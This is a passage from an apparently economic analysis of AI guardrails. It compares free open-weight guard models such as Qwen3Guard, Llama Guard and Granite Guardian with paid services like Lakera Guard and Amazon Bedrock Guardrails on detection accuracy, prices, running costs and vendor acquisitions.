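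*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026), which Red Hat published in October 2026, compares Jev, a family of decision models, with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and speed. Red Hat has an interest in the result because it sells the platform on which customers run those guardrails. The comparison also concerns which technical design suits a large company, and is only indirect evidence on whether free software can replace a paid service.

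On Zentropi's test of how closely models follow a supplied policy, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.045, far below Zentropi's own model. The score suggests that Llama Guard 4 mostly applies the categories it learned in training rather than the supplied policy. It does not mean that the model misses 95% of harmful messages.

Zentropi has an interest in the result, but the gap is so large that the general point is probably right. A company whose paid guardrail blocks topics specific to its business, such as unapproved discounts, would need a policy-reading model to replace it. Llama Guard 4 might still replace a paid filter for standard harms if it catches enough of them.

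### Paid and free products side by side

The most useful direct comparisons come from two studies involving CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. The first, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), tested five specialised guardrails and several general language models on 990 plain prompts, ranging from harmless to harmful, and more than 5,000 that imitated jailbreaks. Lakera Guard was the only proprietary guardrail among the five. The others were NeMo Guardrails, Prompt Guard, LLM Guard and LangKit, a free toolkit from the monitoring company WhyLabs. The study also tested Llama Guard 4 on the plain harmful requests.

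Across 11 categories of harm, Lakera Guard caught an average of 67% of harmful requests and Llama Guard 4 caught 63%. Each category had only about 30 requests, so this gap is too small to show that Lakera's product was better. NeMo Guardrails caught 86%, but the researchers ran it with GPT-3.5, a paid OpenAI model, so the result is for a free toolkit combined with a paid model. Prompt Guard, which is designed to detect only attacks, caught under 5%.

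Lakera Guard caught 78% of jailbreaks, while LLM Guard and NeMo Guardrails each caught about 80%. The study's summary table labels these figures as general detection rates and the figures for plain requests as "adversarial". The headings appear to be swapped, since the "adversarial" figures match the averages in the breakdown by harm.

The study's main finding was that general language models did better than any of the specialised products when simply asked whether a message was harmful. On a combined score with a maximum of 1, GPT-4 got 0.93, NeMo Guardrails 0.82 and Lakera Guard 0.81. In 2025, the strongest substitute for a paid guardrail may therefore have been a second call to the language model the customer was already paying for.

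#### Harmful content

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger study, largely reversed that finding for harmful content. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers and found that the best free guard models caught as much harmful content as the best general models and were usually several times faster. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK's AI Security Institute helped fund the study.

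The first test contained 100 harmful requests for each of 11 kinds of harm, plus 300 harmless requests. A second test paired most of these requests with replies. The researchers ran nearly every system five times and reported the averages. This table shows the results for the two commercial guardrails tested and the main free alternatives.

| Guardrail | Supplier and terms | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
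|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Alibaba, open weights | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | IBM, open weights | 93.1% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict mode | Alibaba, open weights | 92.7% | 0.7% | 92.8% | 0.7% |
| Lakera Guard | Lakera, commercial, tested on its free tier | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 14.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | OpenAI, open weights | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
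| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | NVIDIA, open weights | 87.6% | 0.1% | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| omni-moderation | OpenAI, hosted free of charge | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, open weights | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Microsoft, paid | 52.9% | 1.7% | – | – |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Google, open weights | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

Three free models caught more harmful requests than Lakera Guard and flagged far fewer harmless ones. Lakera Guard caught slightly more harmful replies than Granite Guardian but had many more false alarms. The smallest Qwen3Guard has only 0.6 billion parameters, so almost any company could run it, yet it did better than both commercial products on requests.

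The comparison is not entirely fair to Lakera. The test used the default policy on the free tier, which blocked a fifth of harmless traffic, and a paying customer would probably adjust the settings to lower that rate. A fairer test would tune each product on the same sample of messages and then compare them on new ones.

Azure AI Content Safety's 52.9% is also misleading because Microsoft's filter covers only four kinds of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), while the test covered 11. The filter caught 7% of the requests about hacking and 13% of those about privacy, which it was not designed to detect. On the four categories closest to its own, it caught an average of 87%, compared with about 94% for Qwen3Guard 8B and 68% for Llama Guard 4. Replacing Microsoft's filter with Llama Guard 4 might therefore weaken a company's protection against those harms, but replacing it with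 Qwen3Guard probably would not. Waibl and colleagues ran Microsoft's filter only once and call the result indicative.

Several free models scored very differently in Waibl and colleagues' test than in the Domyn study. The 20B version of gpt-oss-safeguard caught 89% of harmful requests instead of 25%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 70% instead of 33%. ShieldGemma caught less, 18% instead of 45%. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline messages, while the Domyn test included many. Qwen3Guard's results reflect this difference. Counting its "controversial" label as safe lowered the 8B model's recall by about 13 points on the clear-cut requests and the 4B model's by 37 points in the Domyn study.

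Qwen3Guard 8B flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, but that sample is too small to rule out occasional false alarms. The researchers' 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 1.3%, which would mean nearly 13,000 false alarms in the earlier example of a million messages. Lakera Guard's rate of 20.3% would mean about 201,000, so the free model has a clear advantage on ordinary requests even though its exact error rate is uncertain. To lower Qwen3Guard's upper limit to 0.1% by the same method, a company would need to test about 3,800 harmless messages without a false alarm.

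How the researchers write a test can also favour some suppliers. In an early run, a small Mistral model came first with about 97%, apparently because another Mistral model had written some of the harmful requests. After the researchers had a different model rephrase those requests, its score fell to 94%. Public datasets may cause a similar problem, since developers can train on them. Waibl and colleagues wrote 300 harmful requests by hand and took 420 from existing datasets, and the products did worse on the new ones:

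| Guardrail | Requests from existing datasets caught | Hand-written requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 96% | 87% |
| Lakera Guard | 93% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 93% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 81% | 52% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 54% | 48% |

The hand-written requests may have been harder, since several general models also did worse on them. Either way, both free and paid products may score better on public datasets, including those in GuardBench and the Domyn study, than they would on a company's own traffic. Llama Guard 4 has by far the largest gap in this group, which is a reason to test it carefully before relying on it.

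#### Attacks on the model

Free products came less close to replacing paid ones at detecting jailbreaks. Lakera Guard, a paid product, caught 95% of jailbreaks, compared with about 52% for the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. But it also flagged 82% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged about 31%. The best open-weight alternative was gpt-oss-120b, a general model that caught 88% of jailbreaks and flagged 15% of the harmless requests. It took more than ten times as long as Lakera Guard on average, which could be a problem in live chat.

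The researchers were measuring harmful intent, so they counted a harmless question in jailbreak wording as harmless. A security company could reasonably disagree, because someone who disguises a request for a cake recipe as a jailbreak may be probing the chatbot's defences, and the operator may want to know. Part of Lakera Guard's 82% therefore reflects a different view of what a detector should flag, much as Llama Guard's low recall did in the Domyn study.

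For prompt injection, a free detector was a close substitute for a paid one. PIGuard, which academic researchers released in 2025, caught 92% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts, while the paid product Lakera Guard caught 96% and flagged 14%. Prompt Guard 2, the best-known free detector, had few false alarms but caught 94% of the attacks in one dataset and only 23% in the other. A company that chose it over PIGuard would have missed many attacks that PIGuard caught. None of these studies shows how well any product, free or paid, would detect attacks from people who keep adapting their methods.

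#### The missing products

Few independent tests compare paid and free guardrails, and these two cover few paid products. Neither study tested Amazon Bedrock Guardrails or Google's Model Armor. Waibl and colleagues tested Microsoft's content filter but not its attack detector, Prompt Shields. Lakera is the only specialist security vendor whose commercial product appears in either study.

The AI Guardrails Index, published in 2025 by the vendor Guardrails AI, compares 24 systems on six tasks, including some that most free guard models don't attempt, such as spotting mentions of a competitor. But Waibl and colleagues note that Guardrails AI's own products rank first in most categories. A vendor can get this result without misreporting any scores, by choosing tasks its products do well, so the index is weak evidence that paid guardrails are more accurate.

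The evidence therefore supports the theory's assumption that free and paid products are close substitutes for sorting English text into standard harm categories. There is much less evidence about the big cloud services than about Lakera. For attack detection, whether the evidence supports the assumption depends on which free model the buyer chooses.

Free guard models are not yet interchangeable commodities. On the same requests, recall ranged from 18% for ShieldGemma 2B to 95% for Qwen3Guard 8B, and the ranking changed with the definition of harm. A company can download any of them in minutes, but it needs to test them to choose well, and a vendor can charge for that testing even if the classifier it recommends is free.

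## Prices, running costs and adoption

If free guard models compete with paid guardrails, the price of basic filtering should fall towards the cost of computing. Published prices have fallen a long way since 2023, but free models are only one possible reason. Some commercial services still cost less than running a free model.

### The fall in published prices

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced price cuts from 1 December 2024 of 80% for content filters and 85% for denied topics, which block subjects the customer names. Both fell to $0.15 per 1,000 text units, where a text unit is up to 1,000 characters. This implies earlier prices of $0.75 for content filters and $1.00 for denied topics.

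The main price then stayed the same, and AWS's price list, *Amazon Bedrock*, still showed $0.15 in August 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a version that handles typing errors better and supports up to 60 languages, at the same price as the older one.

In June 2026, Amazon added a way to run individual checks at any step of an agent's work. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) points out that an agent often takes dozens of steps to handle one request, so checking every step requires many more checks than a simple chatbot needs. Run this way, a content filter costs $0.07 per 1,000 text units and a check for prompt attacks costs $0.08. Together they cost $0.15, the same as the older content filter, which includes the attack check, so customers save money only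 if they want one without the other.

Microsoft launched Azure AI Content Safety at $0.75 per 1,000 text records, the same as Amazon's old price (Zarfati, 2023, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*). Microsoft defines a record as up to 1,000 characters, just as Amazon defines a text unit. Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, part of a guide to managing costs on Microsoft's cloud, puts the current text rate at $0.38. The price of checking 1,000 images fell from $1.50 to $0.75. Microsoft also lets customers check 5,000 text records a month for free.

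Google Cloud gives customers 2 million free tokens a month and charges $0.10 for each further million. A subscription to Security Command Center, Google's security platform, includes 3 billion tokens a month, enough for about 30 million messages of 400 characters.

Two model developers, Mistral AI and OpenAI, now offer hosted moderation for free. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation* lists the company's first moderation model, from November 2024, at $0.10 per million tokens, but the model's successor is free. Both companies earn money from the models that developers use alongside the filter, so the complement theory predicts a price of zero.

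None of these prices are from specialist vendors such as Lakera. Their contracts may include monitoring and support as well as classification, so a contract price, even if known, would be hard to compare with a per-message rate.

### Why prices fell

The timing of Amazon's price cuts fits competition from free models, as they came a year after Meta released Llama Guard and about six weeks after IBM released Granite Guardian. But AWS's announcement doesn't mention free models, and Amazon cut the price of denied topics, which are rules written by the customer, by 85% and the price of content filters by 80%. Competition from free models should have lowered the price of content filters more, because at the end of 2024 those models were much better at standard harm categories than at customers' own rules. The difference between the two cuts is small, however, and Amazon may have wanted to charge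 the same price for both.

Cheaper computing alone could explain the fall in the price of Amazon's content filters. Amazon still lists the 13B chat version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, at $0.75 per million input tokens, and lists Google's newer Gemma 3 12B, which is about as large, at $0.09, or 88% less. If free guardrail models were pulling guardrail prices down, the price of Amazon's filters should have fallen by more than that, but it fell by slightly less. This comparison is rough, since Amazon may have left the Llama 2 price high because few people still use the model.

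Competition between cloud providers may also explain the price cuts. Amazon and Microsoft once both charged $0.75, but Amazon now charges less than half as much as Microsoft. Microsoft roughly halved its prices for both text and images, which looks more like a general price cut than a response to free text classifiers.

Amazon would have had a reason to cut its guardrail prices even if nobody had released a free guard model. It also sells the models that its guardrails protect, and a safety check that costs more than the reply discourages customers from building a chatbot at all. At 2026 prices, a customer who sends 100 million messages of 400 characters to NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 through Amazon, and gets replies of the same length, pays $2,900 for the model. Content filters on both the messages and the replies add $30,000, and would have added $150,000 at the old rate. The gap between the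 model and filter costs is usually smaller, because most chatbots send long instructions with every message and many companies choose a more expensive model.

These explanations overlap, and prices alone can't separate them. A stronger test would compare filters that free models could replace with filters they couldn't, before and after a good free model appeared. Amazon's 2026 prices hint at the expected pattern. Its cheapest model-based text check, at $0.07, is for harmful content, where free models do best. A check for personal data costs $0.10, and one that tests factual claims in a reply costs $0.17 for each set of rules. But these checks may also need different amounts of computing.

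#### What hosts charge for free models

The prices of hosted open models more directly support the theory that hosts won't charge extra for safety training when any competitor can offer the same weights. Amazon's price list for Sydney includes both the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model and its base model, gpt-oss-20b. The safeguard model costs the same per input token and a third less per output token. Groq, another hosting company, launched gpt-oss-safeguard at the base model's price.

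DeepInfra charges $0.18 per million tokens for Llama Guard 4, twice Amazon's input price for Gemma 3 12B, a general model of the same size. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to hosting companies, lists the same price on its *Meta* page. Customers there paid an average of about $0.19 for input, so they aren't getting discounts. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* page lists an input price of $0.484 per million tokens for Llama Guard 3 8B, an older and smaller model.

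The price of Llama Guard 4 may have risen. Rifx.Online's *Meta*, an entry in a directory of models, listed it at $0.05 in November 2025. This is weak evidence, since a directory can easily be wrong or out of date, but a rise would make sense. Free weights keep prices low only while several hosts offer the model, and Groq stopped offering Llama Guard 4 in March 2026.

### The cost of checking 100 million messages

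Suppose a large service checks 100 million customer messages in a month, each 400 characters long. That is about 100 tokens per message, or 10 billion tokens in total.

Amazon counts each message as one text unit, although the message fills less than half of one. The bill is therefore 100,000 times $0.15, or $15,000. Before the December 2024 price cut, it would have been $75,000. Microsoft also rounds up, so it charges $38,000. Google charges only for the tokens in the messages, about $1,000.

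Llama Guard 4 costs $1,800 for the same 10 billion tokens of customer text, before counting the rest of the prompt, which includes the list of harm categories. If each call contains 100 tokens of customer text and 400 tokens of other prompt text, the bill rises to $9,000. The verdict is only a few tokens long and adds less than $100.

The table assumes 400 tokens of instructions for every open-weight model. For gpt-oss-safeguard it also assumes 200 tokens of written reasoning per message.

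| Service | Published rate | Cost of 100 million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon content filters, before December 2024 | $0.75 per 1,000 text units | $75,000 |
| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | $0.38 per 1,000 text records | $38,000 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B on Cloudflare | $0.484 per million input tokens | $24,200 |
| Amazon content filters, 2026 | $0.15 per 1,000 text units | $15,000 |
| Llama Guard 4 on DeepInfra | $0.18 per million tokens | $9,000 |
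| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B on Amazon | $0.07 per million tokens read, $0.20 per million written | $7,500 |
| Amazon content filters without the attack check | $0.07 per 1,000 text units | $7,000 |
| Google Model Armor | $0.10 per million tokens | $1,000 |
| CoPE-B-S1 on Parasail | $0.01 per million tokens | $500 |
| OpenAI moderation | Free, with limits | $0 |

Google's paid service, Model Armor, costs a ninth as much as a hosted copy of Meta's free model, Llama Guard. Cloudflare's copy of an older Llama Guard costs more than Amazon's paid filter. A company that switched to Llama Guard to save money could therefore pay more. Some paid services also do more for the price. Model Armor, for example, also looks for attacks, malicious links and leaked personal data.

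Buyers pay one cloud 38 times as much as another for similar filtering, so basic filtering is not a true commodity. Many buyers probably don't compare prices. A company that already runs its chatbot on Microsoft's cloud can switch on Microsoft's filter in an afternoon and may never look up what Google charges.

Long messages change the ranking somewhat. Messages of 1,000 characters still count as one text unit each at Amazon, but their tokens raise the bill to $11,700 for Llama Guard 4 and $2,500 for Google. At 1,001 characters, Amazon's price per message doubles.

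Hosts can also discount the repeated instructions. Groq charges half price for input that it has recently processed and stored, which suits a guard model because the policy is the same in every call. If DeepInfra gave the same discount on all 400 instruction tokens, the bill for Llama Guard 4 would fall from $9,000 to $5,400.

The $500 price for CoPE-B-S1 applies after a promotion ends. Zentropi and Parasail, which hosts the model, are giving away the first two trillion tokens, enough for 4 billion messages in this example. Those tokens would cost $20,000 at the regular rate. A new supplier may price below its costs to attract users, so the rate could rise later. If it does, anyone can download the weights and offer the model for less.

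OpenAI's free service has limits that rise as a customer sends more requests and spends more on OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *omni-moderation*, a developer on the free tier can send 5,000 requests a day, or about 150,000 a month. The top tier allows 5,000 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute, which is enough for 216 million messages in a 30-day month at 100 tokens a message. A service with 100 million messages a month would fit within the top tier as long as its busiest minutes weren't much more than twice the average. But a company that buys nothing else from OpenAI couldn't rely on the free service for that volume, because reaching the top tier depends partly on spending.

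### Costs that the rates leave out

A company that runs its own copy of a guard model, instead of paying per token for a shared one, also has to pay for the hours when nobody is writing to the chatbot. To host a customer's own model, Amazon charges $0.05718 a minute for each computing unit. A model the size of Llama Guard 3 8B needs two units, so a copy that runs all month costs about $4,940. Amazon bills in five-minute windows and shuts the copy down after five minutes without a request, but even light traffic keeps it running if messages arrive less than five minutes apart.

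A small shop that gets 10,000 messages a month, spread evenly over day and night, would pay for nearly every one of those windows. Even if all the messages came within an eight-hour day, the private copy would cost about $1,650 a month, compared with $1.50 for Amazon's ready-made content filter. The shop could avoid paying for idle time by using Llama Guard 4 on DeepInfra, where 10,000 checks cost about 90 cents, but the saving of 60 cents a month over Amazon's filter would be too small to justify even ten minutes of work.

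Large companies can save enough to justify some work. If one copy of the model could handle the load, it would be cheaper than Amazon's filter above about 33 million messages a month. Whether one copy is enough depends on how long the messages are and how unevenly they arrive. A company with strict privacy rules might pay for a private copy at any volume.

Staff time can easily cancel out the difference in price. In the example above, moving from Amazon's filter to hosted Llama Guard 4 saves $6,000 a month. If an engineer costs the company $12,000 a month and spends half their time choosing thresholds, testing the model and fixing problems, that work also costs $6,000 a month. Most of it comes at the start, so a company that keeps one model for years saves more than one that has to switch.

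Hosting companies sometimes force users to change models. In February 2026, Groq emailed its users that it was dropping Llama Guard 4 and recommended gpt-oss-safeguard as the replacement. Users who switched had to write a policy for the new model to apply, adapt their software to its output and retest their thresholds. Those who wanted to keep Llama Guard 4 had to move to another host. Amazon's customers also have to retest when Amazon changes its classifiers, but they don't have to rewrite anything.

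A guardrail's errors can cost more than the guardrail itself. Suppose nearly all of the 100 million messages are harmless. A guardrail with a false positive rate one percentage point higher then blocks about a million more harmless messages. If one in a hundred of those leads to a $5 support conversation, the extra cost is $50,000 a month, more than any current bill in the table. Missed attacks and harmful replies could cost even more, but a company can't estimate that cost from traffic figures alone. A buyer with this much traffic should therefore compare error rates before prices.

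### Classifiers that run on ordinary processors

Most guard models need a graphics processor to answer quickly. On the ordinary processors in office computers and cheap servers, they take seconds per message. The Brazilian technology company Quickium and several universities tried to remove this expense. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 8B to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, then trained much smaller models to give the same labels, a technique called distillation. The labelling took about eight hours on a modest graphics processor with 8 gigabytes of memory.

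They tested the results on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, labelled by humans or dataset builders rather than by Llama Guard. Many of the harmless prompts only looked like violations, so false alarms should be rarer on ordinary traffic.

| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Median time, two processor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (the teacher) | 8B | 73.6% | 4.8% | – |
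| DistilBERT | 66M | 77.1% | 10.3% | 28 ms |
| Qwen2.5, compressed for the timing test | 0.5B | 70.8% | 3.8% | 179 ms |

DistilBERT caught slightly more harmful prompts than its teacher model but raised twice as many false alarms. The Qwen model had about the same error rates as Llama Guard with a sixteenth of the parameters. Llama Guard was better at identifying the right category on the cleanest part of the test, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues don't claim to have outperformed it. All three models missed roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts. The small models aren't designed to detect jailbreaks or prompt injections.

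DistilBERT took about 24 milliseconds per prompt on a six-core desktop computer. At that speed, one machine could process 100 million messages in 28 days if they were about as long as the test prompts and arrived at an even pace. Real traffic is uneven, so a service would need several machines to handle busy periods, but the hardware would still cost very little compared with the $15,000 a month that Amazon charges.

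These results suggest that the theory's floor price is very low. When a desktop computer can do most of what an 8B guard model does, a vendor can't charge much for sorting English text into seven kinds of harm. The expensive parts are finding good training data and checking the results, and Meta's free model did much of the labelling here. The small models also depended on a correction for rare categories such as self-harm. Removing the correction from one of the simplest models cut the share of harmful prompts that model caught from 49% to 26%. A company copying the method therefore needs someone who understands such details, and for most buyers that expertise costs more than the computer.

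### Downloads and actual use

Low prices affect vendors only if companies use the free models. Developers often cite downloads as evidence of use. In 2025, IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reported nearly 36,000 downloads from Hugging Face for its three highest-ranked Granite Guardian models and described this as a sign that the public had embraced them. IBM did not say what period the figure covered or how many companies it represented.

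Download counts can make a model look much more popular than it is. Software teams often use automated systems that rebuild and test an application whenever someone changes the code, and these systems may download the model each time. A team that rebuilds its application 20 times a day would produce 600 downloads a month, so 60 such teams could account for all 36,000 of IBM's downloads. The counts also include students and researchers who try a model once and never use it to protect customers.

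Download counts can also miss heavy use. A hosting company may download a guard model once and run it for thousands of customers. NVIDIA, for example, offers Llama Guard 4 as a trial service on its own machines, and use of that service doesn't add to Meta's download count. A large company can also store one copy internally and use it in fifty applications. The classifiers in Quickium's project learned from Llama Guard's labels but run without it, so their use adds no downloads either. Activity on GitHub, where developers share the code for toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails, is no better a measure, since it reflects how many people work on or follow a project rather than how many messages it checks.

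Traffic through hosts is closer to actual use. OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens that the biggest public apps have sent to Llama Guard 4. The top three sent 226 million, 140 million and 72 million, about 438 million in all. At 500 tokens per check, that is fewer than 900,000 checks, which cost about $79 in total at $0.18 per million tokens. The listing gives no period for these totals, but even if the three apps sent that much every day, they would together pay less than $2,400 a month, which is negligible revenue for most vendors.

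OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market, and the companies most likely to use free guards on a large scale have their own machines and no reason to publish their traffic. A survey of what companies run in production could fill this gap, but a list of products would not be enough, because a company may have NeMo Guardrails installed, call Amazon's filter from it, and report using both. To find out whether free models are replacing paid ones, the survey would have to ask what share of messages each product checks, what the company used before, and whether it would otherwise have bought a guardrail.

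## What happened to the companies that sell guardrails

Without a survey of which guardrails companies use, the best evidence of how free models affect guardrail vendors is the vendors' histories. These show what can happen to a vendor but not how often it happens. They also overrepresent success, because startups announce large sales but usually close quietly when they run out of money.

### LLM Guard

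LLM Guard began as a free Python toolkit from the startup Laiyer AI. It runs separate scanners on a chatbot's prompts and replies. Its final version has 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for replies, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*. One scanner can replace a customer's name and card number with placeholders before the message reaches the language model, and another can restore them in the reply. Others look for prompt injections, toxic language, passwords and malicious links. A company picks the scanners it needs and runs them on its own machines.

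The founders hoped to build a business on the free toolkit. Oleksandr Yaremchuk, one of its creators, said in Help Net Security's *LLM Guard* that the team wanted it to become "the market's preferred open-source security toolkit" and would soon release a cloud version.

On 31 January 2024, Protect AI (2024), a security company in Seattle, announced that it had bought Laiyer AI and would sell a commercial version of LLM Guard with more features. It promoted the free code as an advantage over "closed-source, untested options". In the announcement's headline, Protect AI cited over 2.5 million downloads a month, but it explained in the text that these were downloads of Laiyer's models from Hugging Face and that the toolkit itself had only about 13,000. Other programs can use the models without LLM Guard, so the smaller figure better indicates how many developers had tried the toolkit.

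Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest cybersecurity companies, announced in April 2025 that it would buy the guardrail seller Protect AI, but did not disclose the price. SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks buys Protect AI for reported $500M+* (2025) cites a GeekWire report that put it above $500 million, at least 4.6 times the $108.5 million Protect AI had raised from investors. Meta's Llama Guard had been free to download for 16 months by then, so the availability of free guardrails did not prevent a guardrail seller from getting a high price.

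Nobody outside the deal can tell how much of that price was for filtering text. Besides its paid prompt filter, Layer, Protect AI sold tools that scan models for tampering and Recon, which tests AI applications with a library of 450 simulated attacks. Palo Alto Networks launched its own AI security platform, Prisma AIRS, on the day it announced the purchase. That platform already filtered malicious prompts, so Palo Alto Networks may have cared more about Protect AI's other tools, staff and customers.

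Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July and added the company's technology to Prisma AIRS. LLM Guard's last release came out in May, between the announcement and completion of the purchase. On 9 July 2026, the toolkit's owners archived its public code repository. Agent Security Index's security product directory, *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, reports that the project's front page now describes it as no longer developed or maintained. Cankurt reports that Protect AI's notice also covers the models on Hugging Face.

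Two years earlier, Protect AI had said on its *LLM Guard* page that it was "constantly improving and updating the repository". The change makes commercial sense. Laiyer used the free toolkit to find customers, but Palo Alto Networks already had tens of thousands of customers and a paid filter that did much the same thing, so every company that used LLM Guard instead was a possible lost sale.

### When a free security tool loses its maintainer

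Archiving makes a repository read-only. The code still runs, the licence still allows anyone to use it, and a developer who installs LLM Guard gets no error. But nobody updates the scanners to catch new attacks as they appear.

Ben, in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, describes what users lose. When a cloud provider introduces a new format for its access keys, the scanner that looks for leaked keys won't recognise it. The models that detect prompt injection and toxic language will never be retrained. If somebody finds a security flaw in one of the outside packages LLM Guard relies on, each user has to fix it alone. Ben works for Grepture, which sells a replacement, so he has an interest in making the archived toolkit sound dangerous.

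A volunteer project's fixes suggest that he is right about the flaws. PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails* describes a fork, a copy of the code that someone else continues to develop. Its maintainers had published it by June 2026, before the original was archived, and promised to update it faster. They list fixes for a security flaw in the package that masks personal data and a critical one in the library that runs the models. They also fixed bugs in the scanners for prompt injections and malicious links.

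The fork's listed improvements don't include retrained detection models. A company that switches to it gets safer code and a few new checks, but for many attacks it still depends on models whose makers have stopped working on them. The company also has to trust a new maintainer with software that reads every message its customers send. Maintaining a private copy avoids relying on that maintainer, but requires employees who can review and repair the code indefinitely.

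Other free guardrails have lost their original maintainers or stopped receiving updates. Agent Security Index lists five guardrail products that are open source or have an open-source edition: LLM Guard, Vigil, Guardrails AI, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Meta's Purple Llama. Vigil last received new code in January 2024, and Purple Llama's main classifier dates from April 2025. Cankurt recommends Guardrails AI as a maintained replacement for LLM Guard, but Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, bought Guardrails AI in September 2026. Harvey may keep the free framework going, but it earns its income from law firms and corporate legal departments.

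Paid products can be discontinued too. Ben mentions Humanloop, which made software for building AI applications and shut down its product after joining Anthropic. When a hosted service shuts down, its customers can lose the software completely. However, a paying customer can get a contract that obliges the vendor to supply updates or to give a year's notice before stopping. A company that depends on a free guardrail needs to arrange its own backup, for example by keeping a second model tested and ready.

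### Joining a security suite

Many guardrail startups have sold themselves to larger companies. On 16 September 2025, Check Point (2025), best known for firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a company's network, announced an agreement to buy Lakera. Former Google and Meta AI specialists founded Lakera in 2021. Check Point did not publish the price, but CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* and Globes' *Check Point buys Swiss AI security co Lakera* both report an estimate of $300 million, or over $4 million for each of Lakera's 70 employees.

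Check Point now sells Lakera Guard as Check Point AI Guardrails. It still checks prompts and replies, and also checks the commands that agents send to tools and what the tools send back. A more expensive tier finds the agents running in a company and assesses their risks. Check Point's firewall customers can buy all of this from a supplier they already have, without negotiating with a startup or running a separate security review.

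In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, several free models caught more harmful requests than Lakera Guard and raised far fewer false alarms. Check Point could have considered such competition and still agreed to the estimated $300 million price, because it made the deal six weeks before OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard and before most of the free policy-reading models existed. Free models were also weaker substitutes for Lakera Guard at detecting jailbreaks, and a security company's customers worry most about attacks.

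Other sellers took the same route, though some of the buyers were not security companies.

| Seller | Buyer | Date | Buyer's main business | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laiyer AI | Protect AI | January 2024 | AI security | – |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | July 2025 | Cybersecurity | Over $500 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | Cybersecurity | About $300 million |
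| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | Managing and securing application traffic | – |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | August 2026 | Tools for programmers and data scientists | – |
| Guardrails AI | Harvey | September 2026 | Legal AI | – |

SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reports that Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance to its development platform. CTech mentions that SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, Cato Networks bought Aim, and Tenable bought Apex.

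Agent Security Index, a directory, lists 17 guardrails. Large companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta built eight of them, and the other nine came from startups or small projects. Larger companies have bought six of those nine, leaving only Lasso Security, NeuralTrust and the dormant Vigil independent. The directory isn't a random sample and may well have missed small vendors that failed.

### Plugging into a free toolkit

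A vendor can also sell its detector to people who use free software. In March 2025, before it bought Protect AI, Palo Alto Networks offered its paid service to users of NVIDIA's free toolkit, NeMo Guardrails. According to the company's *Securing GenAI with AI Runtime Security and NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails* (2025), the toolkit first compares a customer's message with the developer's rules. If the message breaks one, the toolkit blocks it and replies to the customer. Otherwise it sends the message to Palo Alto Networks' service, which allows or blocks it.

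The company advertised that its service recognises 24 types of prompt injection in eight languages and looks for data leaks and malicious links. A developer who already uses the toolkit can add the paid check in minutes.

The free toolkit barely reduces the number of messages that reach the paid service. Suppose a company receives a million messages, 10,000 of them harmful. Its free checks catch 8,000 of those and wrongly block 1% of the harmless ones, or 9,900. That leaves 982,100 messages for the paid service to inspect, so a vendor that charges by the message would lose less than 2% of its revenue.

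A paid guardrail catches fewer harmful messages when free checks run first. Suppose it detects 90% of harmful messages. Out of 10,000, it would stop 9,000 on its own. If free checks had already stopped 8,000, it would stop only 1,800, and probably fewer, since the messages that get past the first filter tend to be harder to detect. The customer would pay nearly the same bill for a fifth of the benefit. As free checks improve, the vendor may keep its traffic for a while but find its price harder to justify.

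A detector that connects to shared software is also easier to replace. LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* page lists Prisma AIRS and Pangea's paid guardrail alongside OpenAI's free moderation service. A customer that has already connected its application to LiteLLM can try the free option without rebuilding anything. This could put a startup with only one detector out of business, but the risk is modest for a large vendor, which can sell the same customer many other products.

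### Publishing the weights and charging for other things

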